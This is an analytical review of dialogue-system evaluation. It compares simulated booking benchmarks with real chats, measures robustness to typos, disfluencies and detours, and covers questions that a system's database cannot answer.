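High scores in simulation clearly do not carry over to real conversations. Memory Networks get 96.1 percent of responses right in full simulated bookings, 41.1 percent in the calls and 16.7 percent in the chats, even though the chats allow ten attempts per response. They get every response right in about half of the simulated bookings, in none of the calls and in five of the 402 chats. We can't attribute these drops to real users alone, because the correct responses also become harder to guess. The simulated system phrases each thing in only one way, while a human operator can phrase it in many, and even ten attempts may not cover them.

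### Does the same order make a good proxy?

The evidence for Bordes and colleagues' claim is that the four methods other than the rules rank in the same order on Task 5, on Task 6 and on the chats. All six pairs agree, so Kendall's tau is 1. The order is also nearly the same across the simulated tasks, except for a tie and a reversal of 0.1 points, both on the simpler tasks.

The ranking of at least one pair of methods depends on the kind of conversation, so the agreement tells us more about this simulator than it would if the more powerful method won on almost any data. Word matching did better than nearest neighbour in earlier studies of Twitter and Reddit conversations, but far worse in the simulated bookings, the calls and the chats. The researchers suggest that a booking moves forward quickly, so a good reply repeats few of the user's words. If they are right, the simulation reproduced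 a feature of real booking conversations that general conversation does not have.

The size of the gaps between the methods carries over much less well than the methods' ranking. Memory Networks beat supervised embeddings by 20.7 points on Task 5 and by 18.5 on Task 6, but by only 2.1 on the chats. Embeddings beat nearest neighbour by 18.3 points on Task 5, but by only 0.7 on Task 6 and 1.2 on the chats. Bordes and colleagues describe the relative gains on Task 6 as similar to the simulated ones, but the ratios don't really support this. Memory Networks score 1.27 times as high as embeddings on Task 5 and 1.82 times as high on Task 6, while embeddings score 1.32 times as high as nearest neighbour on Task 5 and 1.03 times as high on Task 6.

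Gaps as small as those on the chats could also be due to chance. With four operator messages in each of 402 chats, the test contains about 1,608 responses. The standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives

√(0.167 × 0.833 / 1,608) ≈ 0.93 points for Memory Networks and

√(0.146 × 0.854 / 1,608) ≈ 0.88 points for embeddings.

If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.93² + 0.88²), or about 1.3 points, and the 95 percent margin is about 2.5. The observed lead of 2.1 points is within that margin, and so is the 1.2-point lead of embeddings over nearest neighbour. Only the 3.3-point lead of Memory Networks over nearest neighbour and the very poor result of word matching are outside the margin.

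This calculation is rough. Testing all the methods on the same chats probably makes the true margin smaller, but responses within one chat tend to be right or wrong together, which makes it larger. The per-dialog scores don't settle the matter, since they correspond to five perfect chats for Memory Networks, two each for embeddings and nearest neighbour, and one for word matching. So the chats confirm that Memory Networks are better than the two retrieval methods, but they don't confirm the full ranking of the four methods.

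The top-ten rule makes it somewhat less clear what the chat scores measure. It is fair to a model that ranks "i'm on it" above "i'll check", but it can also reward a method that is no closer to finding a table. The network's five highest-ranked replies in that example all stall the customer, and none contains a time. The paper gives no chat scores for the top-ranked reply alone, so we don't know whether the methods would rank in the same order under the stricter rule used for the other tasks.

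### Two results that did not carry over

The hand-written rules do not fit the pattern. They score 100 percent on every simulated task, ahead of Memory Networks, but 33.3 percent on Task 6, where Memory Networks score 41.1 percent. A developer who chose the method with the best simulated score would have picked the worse of the two for the telephone calls.

This is slightly less damaging than it looks, because anyone who knows how the simulator works can write its patterns as rules, and the researchers designed the tasks to compare methods that have to learn from examples.

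Bordes and colleagues ran the Memory Network with and without the entity-type features, so their results can test whether the gain from these features carries over from simulated to real conversations. The table shows per-response accuracy in percent.

| Task | Familiar names | Familiar names, with entity types | Unfamiliar names | Unfamiliar names, with entity types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Issuing API calls | 99.9 | 100 | 72.3 | 96.5 |
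| 2: Updating API calls | 100 | 98.3 | 78.9 | 94.5 |
| 3: Offering restaurants | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| 4: Phone numbers and addresses | 59.5 | 100 | 57.6 | 100 |
| 5: Full bookings | 96.1 | 93.4 | 65.5 | 77.7 |
| 6: Telephone calls | 41.1 | 41.0 | – | – |

The features solve Task 4 completely and help a great deal with unfamiliar names, but they make no difference on the telephone calls. They could not be tried on the chats because the method needs a knowledge base and the chats have none.

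At least for this change, the full simulated booking was a better guide to the calls than Task 4, which alone would have led a developer to expect a large improvement. In Task 4, the conversation contains the facts about a single restaurant, so only one candidate reply gets the marker for a phone number. A full booking usually lists several restaurants with a phone number each, so the marker is no longer enough to identify the right one. On Task 5 with familiar names, the features lowered accuracy, and the share of perfect bookings fell from 49.4 to 19.7 percent.

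### Methods rather than finished systems

Bordes and colleagues trained and tuned each method separately on each set of conversations. The best Memory Network used three hops for the full bookings, four for the calls and two for the chats. They did not test any model trained on simulated conversations on real customers' messages, or send any model's replies to customers.

The experiment therefore shows that a learning method that does well on simulated bookings also tends to do well on real ones once it is trained on them. This is useful to a researcher who is choosing a method and has real conversations to train it on. It doesn't show how a system trained only in simulation will cope with customers, which is what a company with no real conversations needs to know. *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data* (Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon, 2017) later came closer to testing this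 by adding noise to Task 1, although a program supplied the noise.

### Later models on the telephone calls

Tasks 1 to 6 were public, so other groups soon tried their own models on them. Two changes to these models had very different effects in simulation and on the calls. *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (Liu and Perez, 2016) added gates to a Memory Network to control how much of the information retrieved at each hop passes to the next. Accuracy rose only from 96.1 to 96.3 percent on the simulated Task 5, but from 41.1 to 47.4 percent on the calls in Task 6. A developer who relied on Task 5 would probably have dropped the idea.

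Seo, Min and colleagues (2016), in *Query-Reduction Networks for Question Answering*, found the reverse with a model that revises the user's question as it reads through the conversation. Adding a second layer cut the error rate from 9.4 to 0.6 percent on Task 5, but only from 49.9 to 49.5 percent on Task 6. These error rates may not be exact, because Madotto, Wu and Fung (2018), in *Mem2Seq*, found a mistake in how the released code calculated accuracy. Their corrected accuracy for the model on Task 6 was 43.8 percent.

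Madotto and colleagues' model, Mem2Seq, combines a Memory Network with a component that generates the reply word by word and can copy words from the conversation or the knowledge base. Their paper gives results on both tasks for six models, three of them versions of Mem2Seq.

| Model | Task 5 (%) | Task 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Query-Reduction Network | 99.6 | 43.8 |
| Mem2Seq, 3 hops | 98.2 | 45.0 |
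| Mem2Seq, 6 hops | 97.9 | 42.8 |
| Gated Memory Network | 96.3 | 47.4 |
| Memory Network | 96.1 | 41.1 |
| Mem2Seq, 1 hop | 96.1 | 41.7 |

Of the 15 pairs, ten are in the same order on both tasks, four are reversed and one is tied on Task 5, so tau-b is about 0.41. The rankings agreed perfectly in 2016, when the four methods scored between 4.6 and 96.1 percent on Task 5. The six later models all score between 96.1 and 99.6 percent, which leaves little room to separate them in simulation.

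Other models did only slightly better on the calls. *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Eric and Manning, 2017) used a network that copies words from earlier in the conversation and reached 48.0 percent. Williams and colleagues' Hybrid Code Networks, which combine a neural network with about 250 lines of hand-written code, scored 100 percent on Task 5 with unfamiliar names but at most 55.6 percent on Task 6. No version got more than 1.9 percent of the calls entirely right.

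Low scores like these make the models look worse than they were. *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking for Task-Oriented Dialog* (2017) reports that ten people judged its restaurant system's replies and found 73.6 percent appropriate. Many of these replies did not match the recorded ones. Sometimes the system issued the correct API call at once, while the recorded system first asked the caller to confirm the part of town.

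### Other comparisons with human conversations

The concierge chats remained private, so other groups could not rerun that part of the experiment. Madotto and colleagues did test models on another set of conversations between people, in which crowd workers answered a driver's questions about appointments, weather and navigation. They scored the models from 0 to 100 on how well the names, times and places in their replies matched those in the human replies.

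The models' ranking on the crowd workers' conversations is mostly the reverse of their ranking on Task 5. A plain network that writes replies word by word scored 98.8 percent on Task 5, slightly above the three-hop Mem2Seq at 98.2, but it scored 10.3 on the crowd workers' conversations, where Mem2Seq scored 33.4. Six models appear in both comparisons, and only four of the 15 possible pairs of models are in the same order in both, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.47.

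Task 5 with unfamiliar names predicts the order much better, with 11 of the 15 pairs in the same order and a tau of 0.47. A likely reason is that both tests reward a model for copying a name it has just read instead of recalling one from training. The comparison has weaknesses, since the subject and scoring differ from those of the restaurant tasks, and half of the models are again versions of Mem2Seq. For the six models in the table above, using unfamiliar names lowers the agreement with the telephone calls of Task 6 from 0.41 to 0.20.

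Williams and colleagues took transcripts of real customers using Microsoft's automated text-based support system and labelled the most appropriate action at each point. The system's hand-written rules, developed by customer support professionals, got every action right in 64.9 percent of the test conversations about forgotten passwords and 42.1 percent of those about inaccessible accounts. A Hybrid Code Network outperformed the rules after training on about 30 labelled conversations. On the simulated bookings, rules and Hybrid Code Networks had both scored 100 percent.

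## Typos, self-corrections and detours

In the concierge chats, models faced typing errors, wandering requests, missing facts and unpredictable operators all at once, so their low scores don't reveal how much damage each of these did. A perturbation test can measure one cause at a time. Researchers take tasks on which they already know a system's score, change only the user's wording, and run the system again. Since the task and the correct answer stay the same, the drop

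d = score with the original wording − score with the changed wording

measures the effect of the change. Early tests of this kind used noise that researchers had made up. Later ones increasingly based it on records of how people talk and type.

### Hesitations and corrections

Shalyminov and colleagues added noise to Task 1 of the simulated bookings, in which the system collects four facts and issues an API call. Their program used fixed templates to insert hesitations ("we will be uhm eight"), restarts, in which the user breaks off and begins the sentence again, and corrections ("with french oh no spanish food"). About 40 percent of the user's turns contained a hesitation, 21 percent a correction and 5 percent a restart. They called the result bAbI+, after the original bAbI dialog tasks. The share of corrections is plausible, since in an earlier count they cite, self-corrections occurred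 in 20 percent of turns in everyday British conversation and in 40 percent when two people were working on a task together.

The score was the share of final API calls that were right, since the call contains everything the user asked for. A Memory Network trained on 1,000 clean conversations got all the calls right in clean test conversations, but only 28 percent in noisy ones. When trained on 1,000 noisy conversations instead, it got 53 percent right in noisy test conversations and 99 percent in clean ones.

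The paper does not give separate results for the three kinds of noise, but a rough calculation suggests that corrections alone could explain the fall to 28 percent. If the three kinds occur independently, about 55 percent of user turns contain at least one. The program changed 11,336 turns in 3,998 conversations, which implies about five user turns per conversation. The chance that none of the five contains a correction is 0.79^5, or about 31 percent. A model that handled every "uhm" but failed whenever the user corrected something would therefore score about 31 percent, close to the actual result.

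Accuracy rose slowly with more noisy training data, reaching 65.8 percent with 10,000 conversations and 80.5 percent with 100,000, which is far more than most developers could record. A parser called DyLan, which uses a linguistic grammar to process each sentence word by word, got 100 percent on both clean and noisy conversations. One of the three researchers had developed DyLan, and its grammar covers the same kinds of restarts and corrections that they added to the conversations. The result shows that the request can be recovered from the noisy messages, but not that DyLan could handle everything real customers write.

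### Detours

Real customers also make detours on the way to a booking. They may ask whether the system takes reservations before requesting one, or complain that it has misunderstood them. In *Effects of Naturalistic Variation in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Ganhotra, Moore and colleagues (2020) took nine such patterns from a catalogue of 100 based on conversation analysis, the detailed study of how people talk to each other. They used seven of the nine in the full simulated bookings of Task 5. Rules inserted the user's extra messages and suitable replies into all 1,000 test conversations. The user's goals and the training conversations stayed the same.

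The researchers tested BossNet and GLMP, two of the best neural models of the time. The table shows per-response accuracy in percent, with per-dialog accuracy in parentheses.

| Model | Original | With detours | Unfamiliar names | Unfamiliar names, with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BossNet | 97.8 (67.2) | 90.4 (37.9) | 90.8 (12.1) | 83.7 (7.0) |
| GLMP | 99.2 (88.5) | 87.2 (12.7) | 92.3 (21.8) | 84.0 (5.9) |

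The detours reversed the ranking of the two models. GLMP completed 21 percentage points more of the original bookings without an error than the other model, but 25 points fewer of the bookings with detours. A developer who relied on the original bookings alone would have chosen the model that handles detours worse.

It is harder to say how large a drop to expect in practice. The test is harsh because 981 of the 1,000 conversations contain more than one pattern, but it is also lenient because Ganhotra and colleagues scored only the replies that were already in the original conversations. The transcript already contains a good answer to each detour, so the system only has to resume the booking afterwards.

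The researchers also tried the patterns one at a time on the crowd workers' conversations with drivers. With all the patterns together, GLMP's score for using the right names, times and places fell from 55.4 to 21.1. One pattern, in which the user asks the assistant to say more about something it can do, lowered the score to 27.6 by itself. None of the others lowered it below 50. The researchers note that this pattern adds more text than the others and brings in names from other subjects. GLMP apparently had trouble mainly with the extra material, and much less with being corrected or told that it had misunderstood.

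### Noise that people wrote

Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, relied on people for most of their noise. The three Amazon researchers chose six kinds of variation that are common in messages to automated assistants. Trained annotators rewrote requests to introduce four of them. For the fifth, a program replaced 15 percent of the words with misspellings from public collections of human errors, and for the sixth it put everything in capitals.

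The model was BERT, trained to recognise what kind of request a user is making. The table shows its accuracy in percent before and after each change.

| Change | Example | Air travel requests | Voice assistant commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | BOOK A FLIGHT | 98.8 → 73.1 | 99.0 → 23.3 |
| Synonyms | reserve a flight | 96.9 → 57.6 | 98.8 → 98.3 |
| Abbreviations | san jose 2 nyc | 96.0 → 86.5 | 97.9 → 96.9 |
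| Paraphrases | can you book me a flight | 97.1 → 90.9 | 98.8 → 98.5 |
| Misspellings | buk a flight | 98.8 → 97.3 | 99.0 → 98.7 |
| Other word forms | start booking a flight | 98.0 → 97.1 | 98.0 → 96.9 |

The average drop is 13.5 points, but it depends heavily on which changes one includes. Excluding capitalisation, it is about 6 points, and nearly two thirds of that comes from synonyms in air travel requests. Capitalisation causes a large drop because BERT's software breaks capitalised words into unfamiliar fragments. In the air travel data, the model had learned to rely on single words, so replacing "flight" with "plane" made it treat a question about flights as one about aircraft.

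Misspellings hardly affected how well BERT recognized the type of request, but they made it noticeably worse at recognizing details such as dates and cities. On the air travel requests, its score for details fell from 95.6 to 87.0 out of 100.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *RADDLE*, found a much larger effect on how accurately systems recorded details. They paid crowd workers to rewrite the tourists' messages from MultiWOZ in four ways, leaving names and other values intact. SOLOIST, a language model trained for this kind of conversation, recorded all of the user's requirements correctly on 53.2 percent of the original turns. The figure was 40.3 percent for paraphrased messages, 38.2 for wordy ones, 37.2 for terse ones and 22.7 for mistyped ones. The models had only 50 training conversations for each subject, which probably made them more fragile than a commercial system of the time.

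### What current models lose

Misspellings hurt recent language models much less. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on requests that require calling a software tool. Typos and paraphrases, including paraphrased tool descriptions, lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 points on average. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped 4.9 points from the 70.9 percent it scored without these changes, but the margin of error was about 7 points, so chance could explain the drop. Problems on the software side did far more damage. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered accuracy by roughly 40 points, and temporary tool failures lowered it by about 30.

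In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found somewhat larger losses on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They tried several changes to individual words, such as typos, deleted small words and misplaced spaces, and reported the one that lowered each model's score most. That change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Six smaller open models lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at a higher setting. Ordinary typos are milder than these worst cases, and on one well-known set of questions they lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only about 2 percent.

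An average drop can hide instability, because a model may gain some answers and lose others when the wording changes. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of a model's results into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)].

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question, and P is its wording. Suppose a model gets half of all its answers right. If it gets half of the questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording, all the variance is in the first term. If it gets every question right in half of its wordings, all the variance is in the second. For some models, wording accounted for as much as half of the variance. That share is an upper limit, because each model answered each wording only once and its answers can vary by chance.

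Terse requests are a different problem from misspelled ones, because they often leave something out. A common programming test gives an agent a written report of a software problem and checks whether its repair works. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with 718 requests that real developers sent to programming agents. Of the real requests, 88 percent contained little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7 percent of the test's reports. Most of the real requests were also casual, while nearly all the reports were formal.

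When Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 of the test's tasks to match the real requests, the success rates of seven recent models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, from between 34 and 54 percent to between 30 and 46 percent. They then varied style and content separately, which *Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier study that reworded such tasks, had not done. A casual style slightly helped some models and slightly hurt others. For bug fixes, describing the correct behavior raised success by 8 points. For new features, explaining the reason for the request raised it by up to 7 points. Only 5 percent of real requests included such information. Including steps to reproduce a bug or details of the user's computer had no measurable benefit.

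Contradictions and changes of subject also lower current agents' success rates by several points in live conversations with a simulated customer. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified common kinds of difficult user behaviour in logs of people using agents, and had a language model add them to tasks from τ²-Bench. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81 to 72 percent. Across all 25 model configurations, the average drop was about 7 points, ranging from 2 to 12. Contradictory instructions lowered success rates the most, while vague ones had relatively little effect. The researchers tuned the added behaviour to reduce a strong reference model's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so these drops probably overstate the effect of the same behaviour in ordinary use.

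*PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports the largest recent drops in task completion. It tested nine computer-use agents on requests adapted to different kinds of user. Completion fell by about 19 points for requests from expert users and by about 29 points for those from older people. Such large drops suggest that the requests differed in the information they contained as well as in their wording. An average over all users would hide the ten-point difference between the two groups.

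None of these tests of recent models measures the effect of dialect. Medical tests have used typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English, but these changes do not reproduce the grammar or vocabulary of a dialect.

### Do rankings survive?

Findings seem to conflict on whether rewording changes model rankings. Romanou and colleagues report that a single change of wording alters the rankings in 63 percent of cases. But *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which tested models on paraphrased questions, reports that rankings largely hold even though scores fall.

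A ranking counts as changed even if only two nearly equal models swap places. For example, Kim and colleagues tested seven models, which form 21 pairs. Only two pairs changed order when the requests became realistic, so Kendall's tau is 17/21, or about 0.81. In both cases, MiMo V2.5 Pro overtook a model that had led it by a point or less. All seven models lost between 10 and 16 percent of their original scores, so models with larger leads stayed ahead.

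A model's lead is not guaranteed to carry over. Between GLMP and BossNet, a 21-point lead turned into a 25-point deficit, presumably because the two models handle a long conversation history differently.

### Does the right answer stay the same?

A perturbation test relies on the new wording leaving the correct answer unchanged. This is nearly certain for a misspelled "book", but less certain when a program rewrites a whole message. In medicine, a patient who sounds more frightened may need different advice.

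Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways and gave them to four models, including GPT-4 (*The Medium is the Message*, 2025). They measured the effect of each alteration against how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same message again. Typos changed the advice on whether to manage the problem at home in an extra 7 percent of cases, and colourful, emotional language in an extra 13 percent. In a separate test of diagnosis, typos lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

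The diagnosis figure is harder to interpret than it looks. Putting the text in capitals, adding spaces and swapping the patient's gender each lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Because such different changes had similar effects, something they have in common may explain part of the loss.

To check whether rewriting a case changes the right answer, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, also asked ten physicians to judge original and rewritten cases. No physician saw more than one version of the same case. Colourful rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. On these, averaged over four kinds of change to tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. Some of the sensitivity therefore remains even when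 the physicians' majority advice stays the same. The researchers acknowledge that two messages can receive the same yes-or-no advice without being medically equivalent.

The programming tests have a related weakness. If a developer's request leaves out what the software should do, several repairs may be reasonable, but the test accepts only some of them. A real developer could clarify the request, but in the test the agent gets a single message and cannot ask questions. Some of the 6.4-point drop may therefore come from guesses that an agent would not have to make in a conversation.

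### Can a system simply learn the noise?

A program adds noise in regular patterns, so a model might learn those patterns without getting better at understanding people. Shalyminov and colleagues acknowledge that their noisy test conversations follow the same patterns as their noisy training conversations. The 80.5 percent accuracy after 100,000 conversations may therefore overstate how well the same training would work on real corrections. This problem applies much less to the 28 percent result, because that model was trained only on clean conversations and had no chance to learn the patterns.

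Krone and colleagues tested whether training on artificial misspellings helps a model handle real ones. They trained BERT on misspellings that a program had generated from typical errors and the keyboard layout, then tested it on mistakes that people had made. Its score for extracting details from misspelled air travel requests rose from 87.0 to 94.3, close to the 95.5 it achieved on the original requests.

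The same approach worked less well for abbreviations. Accuracy recovered fully in the test of voice commands, where the artificial abbreviations included 74 percent of those in the test, but rose only from 86.5 to 88.9 percent in the air travel test, where they included 40 percent. Less specific training helped even less. Peng and colleagues trained SOLOIST with small disturbances to the numbers that represent words, and its accuracy on mistyped messages rose only from 22.7 to 23.3 percent.

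Training a model on some kinds of noise can help it handle kinds it wasn't trained on. When Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained a small model on altered wording and confusing duplicate tools, its accuracy with misleading tool descriptions rose from 18.8 to 23.0 percent. Including misleading descriptions in the training raised it to 30.3 percent. Developers can therefore expect artificial noise to help most when it closely resembles what users write. Generating that noise also takes some care. The same researchers had to use an older model to write typos because stronger models tended to correct the text or refuse.

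The main argument for artificial noise is that it isolates a cause, which comparing simulated bookings with the concierge chats cannot do. Only the disfluencies changed in bAbI+, so they must have caused the 72-point drop. The programming tests also separate the effect of casual style from that of missing information. This can't be done with a log because a real customer doesn't send the same request both carefully and in a hurry.

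A perturbation test does not, however, forecast the loss with real users unless the noise is as common in the test as in real use. If the effects of different kinds of noise simply add up, the expected loss is

Σ fₖdₖ,

where fₖ is the share of real conversations that contain noise of kind k and dₖ is the drop it causes in those conversations. If corrections lower success by 20 points and occur in a quarter of conversations, they reduce the overall success rate by 5 points. The tests provide estimates of d, but f has to come from records of real use. Kim and colleagues built the frequencies into their test by matching it to developers' requests, so their 6.4-point drop is closer to a forecast than the others, at least for developers like the ones they studied.

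## Facts and requests outside the database

The perturbation tests changed how users phrased their requests, but the system could still look up what they asked for. Real customers also ask about things that aren't in the database. A parent planning lunch might write, "is there somewhere quiet that can take a pram?" The restaurants in Bordes and colleagues' simulation have fields such as cuisine, price range and phone number, but none for noise or space for a pram.

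### What a database simulator rewards

A simulator that draws its users' goals from a database cannot produce the pram question, because everything its users want and every answer they need is already there. This lets a program judge success by comparison, but it excludes any request the system cannot answer from the database.

A system built for these bookings would probably respond to the parent's question by asking what kind of food she wanted, because her message doesn't mention a cuisine, city, party size or price range. She could answer all its questions and still get a table next to the speakers at the top of a flight of stairs. The booking would count as a success under the scoring rule because the restaurant matched the four facts she gave.

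Such tests favour systems that depend entirely on the database. Suppose System A completes 90 percent of the requests that the database can answer and none of the others. System B also reads restaurants' web pages, which sometimes confuse it, so it completes 85 percent of the database requests and 60 percent of the others. A wins by 5 points in simulation. If q is the share of real customers who want something outside the database, the success rates are

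A: 90(1 − q)

B: 85(1 − q) + 60q.

B is ahead whenever q exceeds 5/65, or about 8 percent.

### Answers in documents

In *Beyond Domain APIs*, Kim, Eric and colleagues at Amazon (2020) extended MultiWOZ, a collection of role-played tourist conversations, to cover questions that its database cannot answer. They gathered answers from FAQ pages about hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. Crowd workers marked where in the conversations a tourist might ask about a given subject, wrote the questions, and turned the FAQ answers into replies. In one example, a tourist asks whether a train allows dogs, whether either of two hotels does, and whether a Chinese restaurant takes American Express.

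When a user asks a question that the database cannot answer, the system must detect this, find the right FAQ entry, and write a reply. If the question is about a pram, the entry might use the word "pushchairs" instead, and the system must check that the entry belongs to the right restaurant.

These conversations became part of the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9), a research competition. Kim, Eric and colleagues (2021) describe its results in a second paper called *Beyond Domain APIs*. The training conversations were all about Cambridge, but about half of the test conversations were about San Francisco, with new places and new FAQ entries. The organisers' baseline system ranked the right entry first for 62 percent of questions, compared with 92 percent for the best of the 24 teams. (The score also counts a question as lost if the system fails to notice it.)

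Crowd workers rated the baseline's replies clearly lower on the questions for San Francisco, the unfamiliar city, than on the Cambridge ones, but they rated the top two teams' replies slightly higher on the San Francisco questions. Unseen data may therefore not always be harder.

The competition still left out part of the pram problem. The organisers assumed that either the database or an FAQ entry could answer every request, so a system never had to respond that it had no answer. In the sample conversation, the tourist also asks only about trains in general or about places that have already come up. The parent has no restaurant in mind yet, so a system would have to check the pram policy of every restaurant before suggesting one.

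### The same questions, spoken

The San Francisco test data included 107 spoken conversations, but the DSTC9 teams received them as transcripts typed by people. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust r u?*, prepared a spoken version for the next competition, DSTC10, by running the users' side through a speech recogniser. The recogniser got about 24 percent of the words wrong. It transcribed "price range" as "pressure engine", and another user's question included the phrase "parking coast".

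The researchers tested the DSTC9 baseline and Knover, an earlier version of the winning entry, on the new data. They also tested TripPy, a program that tracks a user's requirements. The table shows scores in percent.

| System | What it had to do | Written test | Speech recogniser's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Notice a question outside the database | 90.2 | 63.5 |
| Knover | Notice a question outside the database | 94.3 | 62.5 |
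| Baseline | Rank the right FAQ entry first | 62.0 | 44.4 |
| Knover | Rank the right FAQ entry first | 88.7 | 52.6 |
| TripPy | Record all requirements correctly | 54.3 | 0.4 |

(The written test for the first two systems is the full DSTC9 test, which included the typed transcripts.)

The spoken conversations contain 104 questions that the database cannot answer. Judging by the published scores, Knover detected 65 of them and found the right entry for 45, while the baseline detected 66 and found the right entry for 38. Knover led by 27 points on the written test, but its lead here is only seven questions, which could be chance. A system that does not detect the pram question will treat it as an ordinary booking request, so everything it does afterwards is likely to be wrong.

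TripPy recorded all the requirements correctly on only about four of 936 turns. Speech recognition errors explain a small part of this. Its score for individual details, such as the area of a hotel, was 90.8 out of 100 on MultiWOZ, 43.2 on the recogniser's output and 48.6 on typed transcripts of the same speech. Most of the loss must therefore come from the new city and the way people talk, both of which the test changed at once.

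The 21 teams that entered DSTC10 did better mainly by adding artificially varied training data and by combining several models, according to *Knowledge Grounded Task Oriented Dialogue Modeling on Spoken Conversations Track at DSTC10*. Much newer systems still have trouble with speech. In March 2026, Sierra reported that voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51 percent of its customer service tasks with clean audio, and 26 to 38 percent with accents, background noise and interruptions. Many calls failed at the start because the agent misheard a letter in the caller's name or email address and could not verify who was calling.

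### Answers that are opinions

An FAQ page might answer the question about the pram, but probably not the one about quiet, for which the parent would want other customers' opinions. *What do others think?* (Zhao, Gella and colleagues, 2023) added 19,696 questions of this kind to MultiWOZ conversations, such as whether a hotel's wifi is reliable. The answers are in 1,430 reviews of 33 hotels and 110 restaurants. The data became the basis of a DSTC11 track that drew 48 entries from 14 teams (Kim, Gella and colleagues, 2023, *Task-Oriented Conversational Modeling with Subjective Knowledge Track in DSTC11*).

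A question about opinions has no single correct entry. If three reviewers call a restaurant peaceful and one complains about Friday nights, a good reply mentions both views and makes clear which is more common. A system therefore has to find all the relevant sentences, about four per question on average. Zhao and colleagues found that existing models were much worse than people at conveying the balance of opinion.

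Zhao and colleagues also tested whether systems can handle new topics. Of the 2,799 test questions, 1,252 are about aspects of a hotel or restaurant that never come up in training. If noise were one of these, a system that had seen no examples about noise would have to recognise that "we could hear each other talk" answers a question about quiet.

These reviews are tidier than real ones, however, because the researchers told the crowd workers who wrote them which aspects to mention and whether to be positive or negative. The questions also came from a separate round of writing, which may make them too easy to spot. Four language models told them apart from ordinary MultiWOZ requests with over 99 percent accuracy. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other data, and the drop from over 90 percent to about 63 percent on spoken FAQ questions suggests they are right.

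### Agents that search during the conversation

Recent tests require an agent to search documents and then act on what it finds. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a fictional bank with 698 documents about its products, rules and procedures. The agent serves a customer played by a language model and must search the documents for the relevant rules. It must also search them for many of the tools it needs, since 51 tools are mentioned only in the documents. The average task requires information from about 19 documents.

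In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise their credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to find both policies and work out the right order for the two requests. As in τ-bench, success depends on the final state of the database.

The best model at launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5 percent of the 97 tasks. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update, gives 37.4 percent for GPT-5.5. By December 2026, the top three models on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* were Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3 percent, Grok 4.6 at 50.7 percent and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5 percent. The difference between first and third place is less than one task. Leading models score above 80 percent on the older customer service tasks, in which the agent receives the policy and tools at the start.

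Searching is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues gave each model exactly the documents it needed, the best score rose only to 39.7 percent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The models often had trouble applying the rules even when they had them, so we can't attribute the whole gap between the banking tasks and the older ones to unstructured knowledge.

Supplying the documents also changes which models look best. Among the six model configurations in the main comparison, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort came fifth when it was given the right documents and first when it had to find them through a command line. Ten of the 15 pairs are in the same order in both conditions, so Kendall's tau is 0.33. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, and GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by less than a point in the search condition. Still, four of the five reversals involve GPT-5.2,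 which suggests that it was better at finding information than at using it, a strength that a test cannot measure if it supplies the documents.

The bank's documents are still closer to a database than they look. Language models first generated a structured table of products, fees and rules, then turned it into articles. The researchers chose this method partly to keep the documents consistent. A real restaurant's website, by contrast, may list last year's opening hours on one page and this year's on another. The table also lets designers write tasks with one correct outcome. They could do the same for the pram by giving only one restaurant in the documents both a step-free entrance and space beside the tables. "Quiet" would be harder, because they would have to decide how many complaints about noise are too many.

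### Requests that the system does not support

In all these tests, designers prepared an answer for nearly every question. In *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when users ask questions that designers have not prepared for. They argue that tests such as MultiWOZ assume users already know what the system can do, an assumption they call user familiarity bias.

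The researchers asked 20 employees of a technology company to hold five conversations each with GALAXY, one of the best systems trained on MultiWOZ. Ten received closed goals, which were MultiWOZ instructions for booking hotels and restaurants that the system could carry out. The other ten received open goals, which kept part of these instructions but added up to two requests that the system did not support. The researchers selected these requests from a language model's suggestions. The list includes requests similar to the pram question, such as kid-friendly places, wheelchair access and comfortable seating with enough space.

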